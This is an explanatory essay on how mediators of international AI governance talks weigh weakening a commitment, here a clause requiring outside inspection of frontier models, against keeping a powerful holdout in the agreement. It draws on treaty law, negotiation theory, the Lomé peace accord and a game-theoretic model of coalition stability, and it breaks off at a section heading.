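# Trading principles for coalition membership in AI governance negotiations

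## Who negotiates over AI and who mediates

Governments negotiate over artificial intelligence (AI) in several places at once, and the companies that build the most capable systems increasingly take part. A chair, summit host, conference president or sometimes an outside broker steers each negotiation. All of them count as mediators here, whether or not they are neutral. Many eventually have to help decide whether to give up a commitment that other parties see as the purpose of the negotiation, or go ahead without a powerful state or company that refuses it.

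In a hypothetical case, a diplomat is chairing the last week of talks on a treaty about advanced AI. Article 7 of the draft obliges every member to let outside inspectors test its most capable models before release. Forty governments accept it, and several have said publicly that they will not exchange it for benefits of another kind, which makes it a principle and not just a bargaining position. Then one of the two leading AI powers becomes a holdout, announcing that it will stay out unless "shall allow" becomes "should consider allowing". If the chair keeps the wording, her coalition (the states that accept the agreement and are meant to act on it) will have forty members but very few models worth inspecting. If she softens it, the AI power will join, but no member will be obliged to admit inspectors. She might avoid this choice by offering money or a longer deadline, but she has little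 time and also needs the forty governments to agree.

### From a text to a legal duty

How much she concedes depends partly on the kind of text she is writing. In a declaration, governments state what they intend to do. It binds them politically, but no court enforces it, and usually no parliament has to approve it.

A treaty takes longer because states join it in stages. Negotiators first adopt the text, which fixes the wording. A government then signs, which normally signals that it means to join and obliges it only to avoid defeating the treaty's purpose in the meantime. Next the state ratifies, often after a vote in parliament, and so agrees to be legally bound once the treaty enters into force. That usually happens when a set number of states have ratified. The Council of Europe's AI convention requires five, at least three of them members of the Council. A state that likes most of a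 treaty can join with a reservation, a statement that excludes or changes the effect of a clause for that state alone. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969) permits reservations unless the treaty rules them out or they would undercut the treaty's object and purpose.

So a chair who softens a clause to win a signature has bought only the signature. The holdout can still fail to ratify.

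The rule for adopting the text also matters. Under a consensus rule, the chair asks whether any participant objects, and one objection stops the text. Every participant can therefore ask for something in return for not objecting. Under a vote, the Vienna Convention's default for treaty conferences is two thirds of the states present and voting, so the forty could adopt Article 7 over the AI power's objection. But the AI power would then decline to sign and would not be bound. The UN Security Council can bind all UN members, but the United States and China each hold a veto there.

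### The forums as of December 2026

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states, produced the first binding AI treaty through a committee chaired by Thomas Schneider of Switzerland. The talks on autonomous weapons take place in Geneva under an older arms treaty, the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Decisions there require consensus, and Robert in den Bosch, a Dutch diplomat, has chaired the talks since 2024.

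The AI summits have no permanent chair. Britain, South Korea, France and India have each hosted one since 2023, and the host largely decides what the summit is about. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Schuler and colleagues, 2026) describes informal governance and an ad hoc secretariat, with hosts already announced through 2028. The host is both a mediator and an interested party, because a summit with prominent absentees looks like a failure of the host's diplomacy.

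The European Union's code-drafting process is a different kind of negotiation because the parties to win over are companies. The European Commission's AI Office appointed independent experts to chair the groups that wrote a code of practice for general-purpose AI models, which was finished in July 2025. Each company then chose whether to sign, though the EU's AI Act binds it either way.

Direct talks between the United States and China have no mediator. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng led the September 2026 round, which covered trade and critical minerals alongside AI, according to *US, China open high-level talks ahead of Trump-Xi summit* (2026), an Al Jazeera report. The two presidents then agreed, among other things, to a channel for reporting AI incidents. Because the talks cover several subjects, either side can offer a concession on tariffs or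 minerals in exchange for one on AI.

The forum with the widest membership is the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance. A UN advisory body proposed it in September 2024, Spain and Costa Rica led the negotiations, and the General Assembly created it by consensus in August 2025. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, recounts this history in *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* and calls the resolution a "minimum common denominator" outcome. The resolution excludes military uses of AI. The consensus was also weak. The United States did not block the resolution, but it evidently did not feel committed by it. About a month later, Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, told the Security Council that the United States rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI.

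Egriselda López and Rein Tammsaar, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, co-chaired the first session in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports delegations from 163 countries and more than 3,000 participants, while EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), a legal analysis, reports nearly 170 states and more than 4,200 participants. By either count, most of the UN's 193 member states attended.

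*A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the consultations beforehand, governments were the only group to put capacity-building (help for countries to develop and use AI themselves) first, while most other groups put safety first. Governments disagreed about human rights. According to EJIL: Talk!, the statements by the Group of 77 and China (the main bloc of developing countries), Japan and Türkiye did not mention human rights. The EU, Australia and Uruguay wanted AI grounded in international human rights law.

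The co-chairs nevertheless listed human rights as common ground. Their 18-page summary, published on 8 September, names four areas of "emerging convergence", which UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* sets out:

- AI holds promise for development, provided countries weigh its risks and build capacity as well as access.
- Gaps in infrastructure, data and skills persist and need sustained investment.
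- Human rights, and the protection of children in particular, matter throughout the life of an AI system.
- No single government, company or institution can govern AI alone.

López and Tammsaar could write the third point because a chairs' summary is the chairs' own account, so no government has to accept its wording or make a concession. This is probably the gentlest way for a mediator to keep a principle in writing without losing any of the participants. *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026), from the Center on International Cooperation at New York University, reports that keeping all member states involved in the lead-up to Geneva had already taken careful work, down to the choice of themes.

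The next co-chairs, the ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and of South Korea, have a harder job. They must run a second session in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027 and also hold consultations in which governments agree on "common understandings" about priorities, in time for a UN review that September. That text can mention human rights only if the governments that left them out of their statements accept the wording.

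The two leading powers, China and the United States, have each formed a group. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed the founding agreement of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), based in Shanghai. China's fellow founders include Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan and Laos, and President Xi Jinping presented the organisation as an answer to the Global South, as reported in Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). WAICO's declared aim is AI that is beneficial, safe and fair. The American counterpart, Pax Silica, covers supply chains for chips, AI and rare earths. It rests on a nonbinding declaration and had 24 signatories after its June summit.

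Neither WAICO nor Pax Silica seems to require much of its members so far. Speakers at a July discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise saw WAICO as more of an optics exercise than a source of clear commitments, with no Western and few African participants. Several of them also questioned what Pax Silica had to offer without a public roadmap. Kazakhstan has joined both, which also suggests that joining requires little. Still, the two groups change the position of someone mediating a treaty elsewhere, because a government that walks out of that treaty is no longer alone.

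### Who holds the technology

According to Tanner and colleagues, the UN's scientific panel on AI, which reported to the July session, estimated that the United States has roughly 75 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has roughly 15 percent. All other countries share the remaining 10 percent.

A treaty that every country except the United States joined would cover about a quarter of the world's AI computing power. If only China were absent, it would cover about 85 percent. A treaty between only those two countries would cover about 90 percent. These shares are rough, and they measure hardware, not the models trained on it. A country with 15 percent can still build very capable systems, so China's absence might hurt a safety agreement far more than its share suggests. Still, the shares explain why negotiators respond so differently to a threat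 to leave from the United States than to one from an ordinary member.

The number of leading companies is also small. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google train the strongest models available to the public. The US government's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has agreements with those three, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate their models before release. Chinese developers compete largely through open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) describes other countries as facing a difficult choice between these models and the closed American systems. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models of their time, also get invitations that firms seldom get. At the G7 summit in June 2026, heads of government discussed regulation with AI executives over a working lunch.

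This kind of dependence lets a few parties demand large concessions. Tanner and colleagues note that after the US government held up the release of Anthropic's Fable 5, many Pax Silica signatories wanted reassurance about continued access to American frontier models. A government that can withhold what the others need loses less than they do if talks fail. The UN process offers no way around this because, as Chatham House points out, it cannot impose binding constraints on either power.

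### What the two governments say they want

The United States seems to object to global institutions for governing AI more than to international deals in general. On 23 September 2026 Kratsios told the Security Council that his government "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme of control for superintelligence", using President Trump's preferred word for AI. "A prosperous future will not be secured by a global regulator," he added. MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council* also records that he supported international dialogue, so long as it did not lead to global governance. In November Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders that his government opposes "any form of globalist regulation". But CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reports that he told Fox News the same week that he and Xi both wanted moderate safety rules and would work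 on them together.

The Chinese government asks for global rules. At the same Security Council meeting, its ambassador, Fu Cong, called for stronger regulatory frameworks, emergency response mechanisms and cross-border cooperation, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026). Xi said at the White House the next day that the two countries should "ensure that the development of AI is always under human control", as quoted in Hindustan Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*. China's position is also self-interested. In 2025 a Chinese vice foreign minister attacked "artificially imposed technological barriers" at the Security Council. CSIS takes this as a reference to American export controls and reads China's support for UN governance as a way to blunt the American lead.

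A concession that suits one of these governments may therefore do nothing for the other. Vaguer language on human rights might make a text easier for the Chinese government to accept, but it would not address the American objection to any global authority. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, suggested to the Security Council that countries instead seek narrow agreements they can all support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. This approach keeps every country in by asking for less from the start. That may be sensible, or it may be the same trade of weaker terms for wider membership, made earlier and less openly.

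Before redrafting Article 7 to bring in the AI power, the chair has to settle several questions. The first is whether she would be giving up the duty to admit inspectors or only one way of phrasing it. The second is whether the treaty would be empty without this state or merely less impressive. The third is whether the decision is hers to make, since forty governments have made promises at home about that clause. The last is whether the concession would work, meaning that the AI power would sign, ratify, stay, and do something it would not have done anyway.

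## What counts as trading a principle

The chair's first question is whether a new wording gives up the duty to admit inspectors or only rephrases it. This is harder to answer than it looks because delegations have reasons to obscure the difference. A government that wants larger concessions in return will call an ordinary preference a principle, and one that has just given up a principle will tell its parliament that it agreed to better wording.

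### Positions, interests and principles

Roger Fisher and William Ury's negotiation manual *Getting to Yes* (1981) separates a position, which is what a party demands, from an interest, which is why the party wants it. In one of its examples, two men in a library quarrel over how far to open a window. When the librarian asks each man why, one says he wants fresh air and the other says he wants to avoid a draught, so she opens a window in the next room.

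The same approach might rescue Article 7. If the AI power objects to inspectors because it fears they will carry trade secrets to its rivals, the inspectors could test models on the developer's premises and take no copies away. Nobody would have traded a principle, because the forty governments would still have their tests and the AI power would still have its secrets.

An opening position is a demand that a party expects to give up in part. If supporters of a draft propose 90 days of testing but privately expect 30, they can accept 45 without losing anything they meant to keep. A government that has only an interest in inspections would drop them entirely for a large enough concession, but one that holds them as a principle refuses to trade them for anything.

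A chair can only hear what a party says, and the party may be bluffing. The philosopher Avishai Margalit (2005), in his lectures *Indecent Compromise* and *Decent Peace*, describes a familiar tactic in which a party commits itself so firmly to a demand that the other side has to accept it. His example is Anwar Sadat, the Egyptian president, who told the Israeli parliament in 1977 that Egypt's soil was not open to bargaining. Margalit adds that such language is very hard to take back. A principle that started as a tactic can therefore become a real constraint.

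Fisher and Ury's term "principled negotiation" is confusing because their principles are outside yardsticks such as market value, expert opinion or law. The legal philosopher David Luban (1985), in *Bargaining and Compromise*, points out that each party will favour the yardstick that gives it most, so the method seems to need norms that the parties already share. In AI talks, the AI power would presumably propose its own national testing standards, and the forty would propose an international one. Luban also wrote that if you negotiate "you treat your principles as mere interests" (quoted by Carrie Menkel-Meadow in *The Ethics of Compromise*). That seems too strong, because a chair who moves the tests to the developer's premises has negotiated over Article 7 without offering to trade away its purpose.

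Luban is more persuasive about how to measure success. Much of the research he reviewed counted a negotiation as successful if it produced an agreement, and by that measure a delegate's loyalty to her own side's proposals looks like a defect. He asks whether failing to settle is never in a party's best interests. If governments judge a chair by whether the AI power signs, they give her the same bias toward agreement.

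### Three moves that look like a trade

Trading a principle means changing a commitment so that it forbids or requires less, in exchange for a party joining or staying in the agreement. Some ordinary bargaining looks similar to outside observers.

Splitting a difference does not trade a principle. Margalit imagines that Abraham would pay up to 450 shekels for a burial plot that its owner, Ephron, values at 200. Any price in between benefits both, and 325 is halfway. They disagree only about an amount, so neither gives up a commitment. The number of days that inspectors get is a similar question, at least until it falls so low, say to one afternoon, that they cannot test much and the duty to allow inspections is empty.

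Margalit also describes compromises in which the parties redescribe their dispute. He thinks that if Jews and Muslims agreed to argue about the use of the Temple Mount in Jerusalem rather than sovereignty over it, they would have taken the main step. The same approach might help with the American objection to a global regulator. The parties could argue about what inspectors get to see instead of who has authority over AI companies.

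A mediator can also leave Article 7 unchanged and offer the AI power a side payment for accepting it, such as tariff relief or a seat on the governing body. The side payment may be expensive or unwise, but it doesn't change any member's obligations under the draft.

The hardest case to classify is a phrase that each side interprets differently. Suppose Article 7 gives inspectors "appropriate access". The forty take this to mean running their own tests, while the AI power takes it to mean reading a summary of the developer's tests. Neither side has conceded anything at signing. The outcome depends on who later decides what "appropriate" means. If a court or a vote of the members decides, the forty may well win. If each member decides for itself, the chair should count the phrase as a trade, because the AI power has obtained the weaker clause and the forty have a phrase they can defend at home.

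### Seven ways to give up one clause

Suppose Article 7 reads in full: "From 1 January 2028, every member shall allow outside inspectors to run full safety tests on each frontier model built on its territory before the model's release." In effect, it forbids members to allow the release of a frontier model before outside inspectors have fully tested it. For any rewrite, the chair can ask whether it would let a member do what the original forbade.

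| Change | New wording | What a member could now do |
|---|---|---|
| Narrower scope | "each frontier model built for civilian use" | Put military models into service untested |
| Lower standard | "a basic safety check" | Release a model after a check that could miss serious dangers |
| "Should" for "shall" | "every member should allow" | Turn the inspectors away and accept some criticism |
| Later start | "From 1 January 2033" | Release untested models for five more years |
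| Opt-in | "every member that has accepted this article shall" | Join the treaty and never accept the article |
| No inspection | "shall require developers to run" | Leave the testing to the companies, with no outsider present |
| Vaguer wording | "shall provide for appropriate testing" | Decide for itself what is appropriate |

All seven changes trade the principle. If all of them were made, a government could still announce the result as an article on AI testing, but the text would read something like "From 1 January 2033, members that have accepted this article should encourage developers to carry out appropriate checks on civilian models."

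Other changes pass the test because they give no one the freedom to release an untested model. If the AI power dislikes the word "inspectors", the chair can call them "visiting experts". If it distrusts particular nationalities, she can let each member choose its inspectors from an approved list, as long as everyone on the list is independent.

The test is limited because it gives only a yes or a no. An exemption for small university models gets the same result as an exemption for every military system, and a delay gets the same result as a permanent loss. A delay to a fixed date is usually a milder concession than the others because it ends without further negotiation, whereas a delay until "adequate testing capacity exists" may never end. Even so, a five-year delay could cover several generations of models. An opt-in is easy to underrate because the strict wording stays in the text. The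 Council of Europe's AI convention gives its members a choice of this general kind about private companies.

Removing inspection is the change the test is most likely to miss. The loss is obvious in Article 7, where inspection is the commitment itself. But suppose a treaty bans using AI to develop biological weapons, and a second article provides for inspectors. Without the second article, the ban would still bind every member, but members would be much less likely to find out if one broke it. So the chair also needs to ask whether the other members could still detect a breach.

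### What happens when someone offers a price

Experiments on people with absolute commitments suggest that a side payment can backfire, although it looks like the safer choice because it leaves the text unchanged. In *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict*, Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007) presented hypothetical peace deals to 601 Israeli settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students, half of whom identified with Hamas or its smaller ally, Palestinian Islamic Jihad. All the participants opposed the compromises in the deals. The researchers classed those who also rejected any exchange over the issue, however great the benefit to their people, as moral absolutists. This group made up 46 percent of the settlers, 54 percent of the students and around 80 percent of the refugees.

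The researchers randomly divided participants into three groups. The first group judged a bare deal. In one experiment with settlers, Israel would give up 99 percent of the West Bank, absorb no refugees and accept a Palestinian state. The second group judged the same deal with an added payment from the United States of $1 billion a year for 100 years. The third group judged the deal without the payment, but with the Palestinians giving up their claim to a right of return, which is sacred to them. This concession changed nothing in practice, because the bare deal already kept the refugees out of Israel.

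Participants without an absolute commitment opposed the deal less when it came with money. Among the absolutists, money increased anger and support for violent opposition. Some versions of the deal offered a life free of war instead of money, and the absolutists reacted the same way. Symbolic concessions from the other side softened their reactions. Among the students, the odds of intense anger and disgust fell by about half. The absolutists did not seem to think deals with symbolic concessions were more likely to work, so optimism probably does not explain the change.

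Participants were randomly assigned to deals, so it is fairly safe to conclude that the offers caused these reactions. The evidence that symbolic concessions reduce anger is stronger than the evidence that they reduce support for violence. Ginges and colleagues report less support for violence among settlers and refugees but not among students, and one of the settler results fell just short of statistical significance.

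Before the chair makes any offers, she should find out which of the forty governments hold Article 7 in this absolute way. She could ask the researchers' question, "Is there any benefit, however large, for which you would accept this?" An offer of development funding in return for a softer clause may insult governments that answer no. They might move further if the AI power also gave up something it treats as a principle, perhaps by acknowledging that other countries have a legitimate claim to know what its models can do. The same caution applies to the holdout, because if American officials reject global control of AI on principle, a bigger side payment might only harden their opposition.

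It is unclear how far these results carry over. Scott Atran, one of the researchers, wrote in a 2016 essay for the Library of Social Science that work with Indonesians, Indians, Afghans and Iranians, as well as Israelis and Palestinians, had also shown that material offers can backfire. One issue was Iran's right to nuclear capability, which had no religious meaning at first. This is probably the closest case to AI, because it concerns a technology that a state believes it is entitled to.

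But the participants in the 2007 experiments were members of the public judging imaginary deals, and many had homes or family history at stake. Diplomats follow instructions from ministries that must also consider trade and security. Ginges and colleagues do quote leaders who talked much as the absolutists did, but a few interviews are weak evidence. Ghazi Hamad, a Hamas spokesman, said in 2006 that if Israel apologised for 1948, the two sides could then talk about negotiating over the right of return. *What Sustains Wars*, a 2025 paper on fighters' motives, concludes that business-like bargaining would probably fail in such conflicts, but acknowledges that they also involve much ordinary calculation. The effect is likely to be weaker in AI talks, and strongest there on subjects such as human rights or autonomous weapons, where a government may have to answer to voters who feel as the absolutists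 did.

### Compromises that nobody should make

People who refuse to trade a commitment for anything are not necessarily right to refuse, but Margalit thinks they sometimes are. He would give up a good deal of justice for peace, but he rules out what he calls a rotten compromise, an agreement that sets up or maintains a regime of cruelty and humiliation. By humiliation he means treating human beings as if they were not human. He argues that morality is about what people owe one another simply because they are human. A regime that denies the humanity of some of its people attacks this basis of morality, so he thinks one must refuse to help it "come what may".

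Margalit's main test case is the US Constitution, in which the framers traded principle for membership. To form a union that included the slave states, they protected the import of slaves until 1808 and required the return of those who escaped. Margalit asks whether the framers could have believed in good faith that the union would end slavery, and how soon. He sets the limit at about one generation because, he argues, nobody may sacrifice the whole lives of some people for the benefit of their successors. In a 2009 talk, *On Compromise and Rotten Compromises*, he more bluntly called the recognition of slavery a cockroach in the soup, rather than a fly in the ointment that one can pick out.

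The political scientists Amy Gutmann and Dennis Thompson object that the cut-off is arbitrary. Paul Starr's review *Cockroaches and Compromise* (2012) explains that they instead favour compromises that improve on the status quo, unless accepting one would block a better one later. Under this rule, a deal that made an inhuman regime less cruel, or less likely to survive, could be worth having even if ending the regime took longer than a generation. Starr agrees that the limit is somewhat arbitrary but worries that Gutmann and Thompson's rule gives leaders no sense that anything is forbidden.

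In the lectures, Margalit admits that "come what may" is an overstatement, since one should accept a rotten compromise if it prevents much worse cruelty and humiliation. That exception turns an absolute ban into a very heavy burden of proof, and negotiators can often argue that the alternative is worse. In a review of Margalit's book, Joe Hoover (2010) adds that cases with settled verdicts, such as those from the Second World War, help little with present ones, where nobody yet knows what a compromise will lead to.

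Few AI clauses come close to crossing Margalit's line. Weakening Article 7 might be reckless, but it would not set up a regime of cruelty. A treaty that won over a government by approving its use of AI to persecute a minority would cross the line. Most hard choices in AI talks are closer to what *Political compromise and dirty hands* (2022) calls dirty compromises, which people ought to make even though they involve a moral wrong.

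### A mediator's own limits at Lomé

Mediators may have principles that the parties do not share. In January 1999 the rebels of the Revolutionary United Front attacked Freetown, the capital of Sierra Leone, and killed, maimed or raped thousands of people. By the time talks opened in Lomé, Togo, that spring, the rebels controlled over two thirds of the country. Priscilla Hayner interviewed many of the participants for *Negotiating peace in Sierra Leone* (2007) and found that almost none of them thought peace would have been possible without some amnesty. The accord gave the rebel leader, Foday Sankoh, a full pardon. It also barred legal action against fighters on all sides for anything they had done in pursuit of their aims since March 1991.

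During the talks, UN headquarters sent its envoys guidelines that barred them from condoning an amnesty for genocide, war crimes or crimes against humanity. But one UN official told Hayner that without a UN signature there would have been no mandate for a UN mission. Francis Okelo, the UN envoy and deputy chair of the talks, signed, but he added a note beside his signature saying that the UN understood the amnesty not to cover such crimes. He had decided to do this only the day before, and the other delegates did not know. Sankoh, who had already signed, asked aloud whether they were going to try him, and no one answered.

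Even with the note, the accord gave up a principle by the test for Article 7, because Sierra Leone had promised not to prosecute people for atrocities. Okelo had signed only as a witness, according to UN Peacemaker, the UN's database of peace agreements, and his note could not change the parties' promises. The note was useful mainly because it kept the UN free to act later. In May 2000 the peace nearly collapsed, and the authorities arrested Sankoh after his guards fired on protesters. The Security Council then cited the note when it called for a Special Court, which later indicted 13 people.

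The note's importance is easy to overstate, because the court doubted its legal weight and the amnesty had never covered crimes committed after the accord. The note also made the rebels suspicious, and some analysts think fear of trial slowed their disarmament, though others blame the late arrival of peacekeepers. The chair of AI treaty talks could follow Okelo's example by putting a statement on the record, but it would matter only if an institution behind her had the power to act on it later.

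Negotiators may have had a better option earlier. Michael O'Flaherty, a senior UN human rights official who followed the talks closely, argued that the amnesty could have excluded the worst crimes or depended on cooperation with a truth commission. Negotiators explored neither idea, which he thought might reflect "a failure of imagination". The rebels' legal adviser later told Hayner that he had understood the amnesty could depend on cooperation with the commission, but the accord did not say so.

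The parties also used side payments. The rebels received four cabinet posts, and Sankoh became chairman of a commission on strategic resources, with the status of vice president. Foreign human rights groups condemned the amnesty, but Hayner found that Sierra Leoneans were angrier about the jobs.

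## Why wider membership tends to weaken an agreement

Bringing another government into an agreement often means weakening its terms. Why this happens, and whether weaker terms might sometimes do more good, depends on the agreement's breadth and depth. Breadth is how many of the relevant actors it includes. Depth is how much it makes its members act differently than they would have without it. If 190 governments join a treaty and none of them acts differently because of it, the treaty is very broad but has no depth.

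Researchers have two main reasons to expect agreements to be weaker when more governments join. Governments that dislike a strict rule can refuse to agree to it, and governments that like the rule may still prefer to let others follow it without following it themselves.

### The least enthusiastic party

Arild Underdal, a Norwegian political scientist, worked out the first reason in a 1980 book on fisheries in the north-east Atlantic. His "law of the least ambitious programme" rests on three premises, according to Hovi and Sprinz, in *The Limits of the Law of the Least Ambitious Program* (2006):

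- International decisions are mostly agreements, so a rule needs the consent of every state that would have to follow it.
- Governments judge a proposal by the consequences they expect from it.
- Each government counts only its own gains and losses.

On Article 7, the forty governments would accept full testing, but the AI power would accept nothing stricter than "should consider allowing". It counts only its own payoff, so the benefit to the forty gives it no reason to accept more. The rule needs the AI power's consent, so only the version it accepts can pass. In Underdal's words, "collective action will be limited to those measures acceptable to the least enthusiastic party".

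A government will take part in an agreement only if it expects to do at least as well inside it as outside. This condition is called a participation constraint. Each new party adds its own constraint, while the existing ones still apply. On these premises, widening a treaty can weaken it but cannot strengthen it.

Underdal restricted the law to cases where the parties consider a rule "only on its own merits", so it would not cover a deal in which the AI power accepted inspectors in return for tariff relief. In 1998 he also restricted the veto to pivotal members, those without which an agreement cannot take effect or achieve its aim. The Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, took effect without the United States, which had rejected it.

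Hovi and Sprinz think the law holds less often than people suppose, partly because many international bodies vote. Voting may not help the chair much, though, because diplomats often seek consensus even where they could vote. In a database of environmental agreements that Hovi and Sprinz cite, unanimity or consensus was the written rule in 47 percent of cases and the actual practice in 79 percent. A government that loses a vote on a new treaty can also decline to join.

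Their point that existing rules are hard to change when every member must agree is more useful to her. When the UN Security Council considered sanctions on Iraq in 1990, any permanent member could have blocked them. Once the sanctions were in force, any permanent member could block their removal, so the outcome depended on the most enthusiastic government instead of the least enthusiastic one. In 1996 and 1997, Britain led a group of governments that wanted to limit the powers of the European Court of Justice, but they failed because the change needed unanimity. If the forty adopted a strict Article 7 and required consensus for amendments, the AI power could not soften it after joining without every other member's agreement. It could still stay out, or join and later leave.

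The order of votes can also affect which article is adopted. Suppose the AI power would accept the strict article rather than have no treaty. If the chair puts the strict article to a vote first, the AI power will reject it, knowing that the forty will then settle for the soft one. If she puts the soft article first, the forty can safely reject it, because the AI power will then accept the strict one. This depends on the AI power really preferring the strict article to no treaty, and a holdout has a strong incentive to deny that preference.

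Other governments can sometimes find out whether the denial is true. In the 1980s Britain was the most reluctant party in European talks on pollution from large combustion plants. The other governments compensated Britain's allies until Britain had none left, and it then gave way even though it had a veto. But if the AI power really prefers no treaty to a strict one, none of this helps the chair, and Underdal's law applies to her almost exactly.

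### Full compliance with modest terms

A shallow agreement is easy to mistake for a success because its members comply with it. In the early 1990s, scholars found that states mostly kept to their treaties with very little enforcement, and inferred that future treaties would not need much either. In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) accept the finding but reject the inference.

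They imagine a school board member who wants to know whether cuts to music teaching have done any harm. She attends fifteen concerts in her own district, which has cut rehearsals by 75 percent, and fifteen in a district that has cut nothing. She hears few mistakes in either and concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money. But the orchestras with fewer rehearsals may have switched to easier pieces. Governments also choose which treaties to attempt, and seldom spend years negotiating one they expect to break.

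Judging a compliance record requires knowing how hard the treaty was to keep. Downs and colleagues measure this by depth, the extent to which a treaty changes what states would have done without it. They suggest estimating what states would have done from their behavior when they signed, or from the trend before that, and admit that either estimate is crude. For AI, compliance and depth could differ greatly. Several American developers already let a US government body test their models before release, so a clause requiring only this would have a perfect compliance record in the United States while changing almost nothing there.

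Deeper agreements are also harder to enforce. Downs and colleagues imagine two countries that each charge tariffs of 100 percent and agree to cut them. The deeper the cut, the more either country gains by cheating while the other keeps its word. In their example, the threat of suspending the agreement for two periods is enough to sustain a cut of 5 percent. Even the threat of ending it permanently cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 percent.

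*Is there a "Depth versus Participation" dilemma in international cooperation?* (2013), by Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues, quotes a passage that uses the Mediterranean Plan, an agreement on pollution in that sea, as an example of breadth at the expense of depth. According to the passage, negotiators reached consensus by removing every meaningful limit on dumping, and they provided no way to enforce the minimal limits that remained. Pollution then increased and dolphin hunting continued.

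The passage also mentions that people widely ignored a European Union ban on drift nets longer than 2.5 kilometres. This example doesn't support the argument well, because the ban was a specific rule from a different body and still failed. We also don't know how polluted the sea would have become under a stricter plan with fewer members.

### Ten equal countries

The second reason is free riding, which can weaken an agreement even when every government wants the problem solved. Grabisch, Parilina and colleagues (2026), in *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation*, review three decades of models of free riding. They credit the economist Scott Barrett (1994), along with Carlo Carraro and Domenico Siniscalco (1993), with showing that an agreement without extra incentives typically attracts only two or three countries.

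In these models, no outside authority can compel countries to take part, so an agreement must be self-enforcing, meaning that no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining. In a small version, ten identical countries each decide how much restraint to exercise. A unit of restraint might be a month of extra safety testing before an AI model is released. Each unit adds 1 to every country's payoff. Exercising q units reduces a country's own payoff by q²/2, so each further unit reduces it by more than the last. If the ten countries' restraint adds up to Q, a country's payoff is Q − q²/2.

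A country acting alone adds restraint until the extra cost, q, equals its own extra benefit, 1, so it chooses q = 1. Without a treaty, total restraint is 10, and each country's payoff is 10 − 0.5 = 9.5. If the ten countries acted for their common good, each would count the benefit to all ten and choose q = 10. Total restraint would be 100, and each country's payoff would be 100 − 50 = 50.

If k countries sign a treaty that maximizes their combined payoff, each member counts the benefit to all k members and so chooses q = k, while each outsider stays at q = 1. In a treaty of four, total restraint is 4 × 4 + 6 = 22, and a member's payoff is 22 − 8 = 14. If one member leaves, it drops to 1, and the other three cut their restraint from 4 to 3 because each now counts one member fewer. Total restraint falls to 16, but the leaver's costs fall from 8 to 0.5, so its payoff rises to 15.5. Each member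 therefore gains by leaving, and a treaty of four is unstable.

A treaty with three members is stable. Each member's payoff is 16 − 4.5 = 11.5, and it would gain nothing by leaving, since its payoff would then be 12 − 0.5 = 11.5. An outsider would lose by joining, because its payoff would fall from 15.5 to 14.

The calculation for weaker terms is much the same. Let the treaty set a share *a* of the joint optimum, so that q = *a*k. A member stays if its payoff inside is at least as high as its payoff after leaving:

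*a*k² + (10 − k) − *a*²k²/2 ≥ *a*(k − 1)² + (11 − k) − 1/2

This simplifies to the stability condition:

*a*²k² − 2*a*(2k − 1) + 1 ≤ 0

For the full joint optimum, *a* = 1 and the condition becomes (k − 1)(k − 3) ≤ 0, so the treaty can have at most three members. With *a* = 0.5 the limit is six, and with *a* = 0.35 it is ten. The total number of countries cancels out, so a treaty with *a* = 1 would hold only three members even in a world of two hundred countries. Harstad (2024) derives the same limit in *On International Cooperation* and shows that it does not depend on how burdensome restraint is or how much good it does.

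| Share of the joint optimum | Members | Restraint per member | Total restraint | Member's payoff | Outsider's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No treaty | 0 | – | 10 | – | 9.5 |
| 100% | 3 | 3 | 16 | 11.5 | 15.5 |
| 80% | 3 | 2.4 | 14.2 | 11.3 | 13.7 |
| 50% | 6 | 3 | 22 | 17.5 | 21.5 |
| 35% | 10 | 3.5 | 35 | 28.9 | – |
| 20% | 10 | 2 | 20 | 18 | – |
| Full cooperation, if someone could enforce it | 10 | 10 | 100 | 50 | – |

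Lowering the terms from the full joint optimum to half of it raises total restraint from 16 to 22, and every country gains. The three original members see their payoffs rise from 11.5 to 17.5, the three that join from 15.5 to 17.5, and the four that stay out from 15.5 to 21.5. The idea that weaker terms can achieve more comes from *Modesty May Pay!* (Finus and Maus, 2008), which uses it to explain why some real treaties have far more members than the standard models predict.

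But a concession that brings in no new members reduces total restraint. With terms set at 80 percent of the joint optimum, the treaty still has three members, and total restraint falls to 14.2. Once all ten have joined, at about 35 percent, weakening the terms further also reduces total restraint. Even the best of these treaties achieves about a third of what full cooperation would.

The effect of modest terms also depends on whether a treaty already exists. An earlier version of the paper, *Modesty Pays* (Finus 2004), showed that if a strict treaty is already in place, outsiders will join a more modest one only if total effort rises. If no treaty exists, as in the chair's case, Finus could not rule out that countries would settle for modest terms that achieve less than strict ones, though he thought it unlikely.

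### What the result depends on

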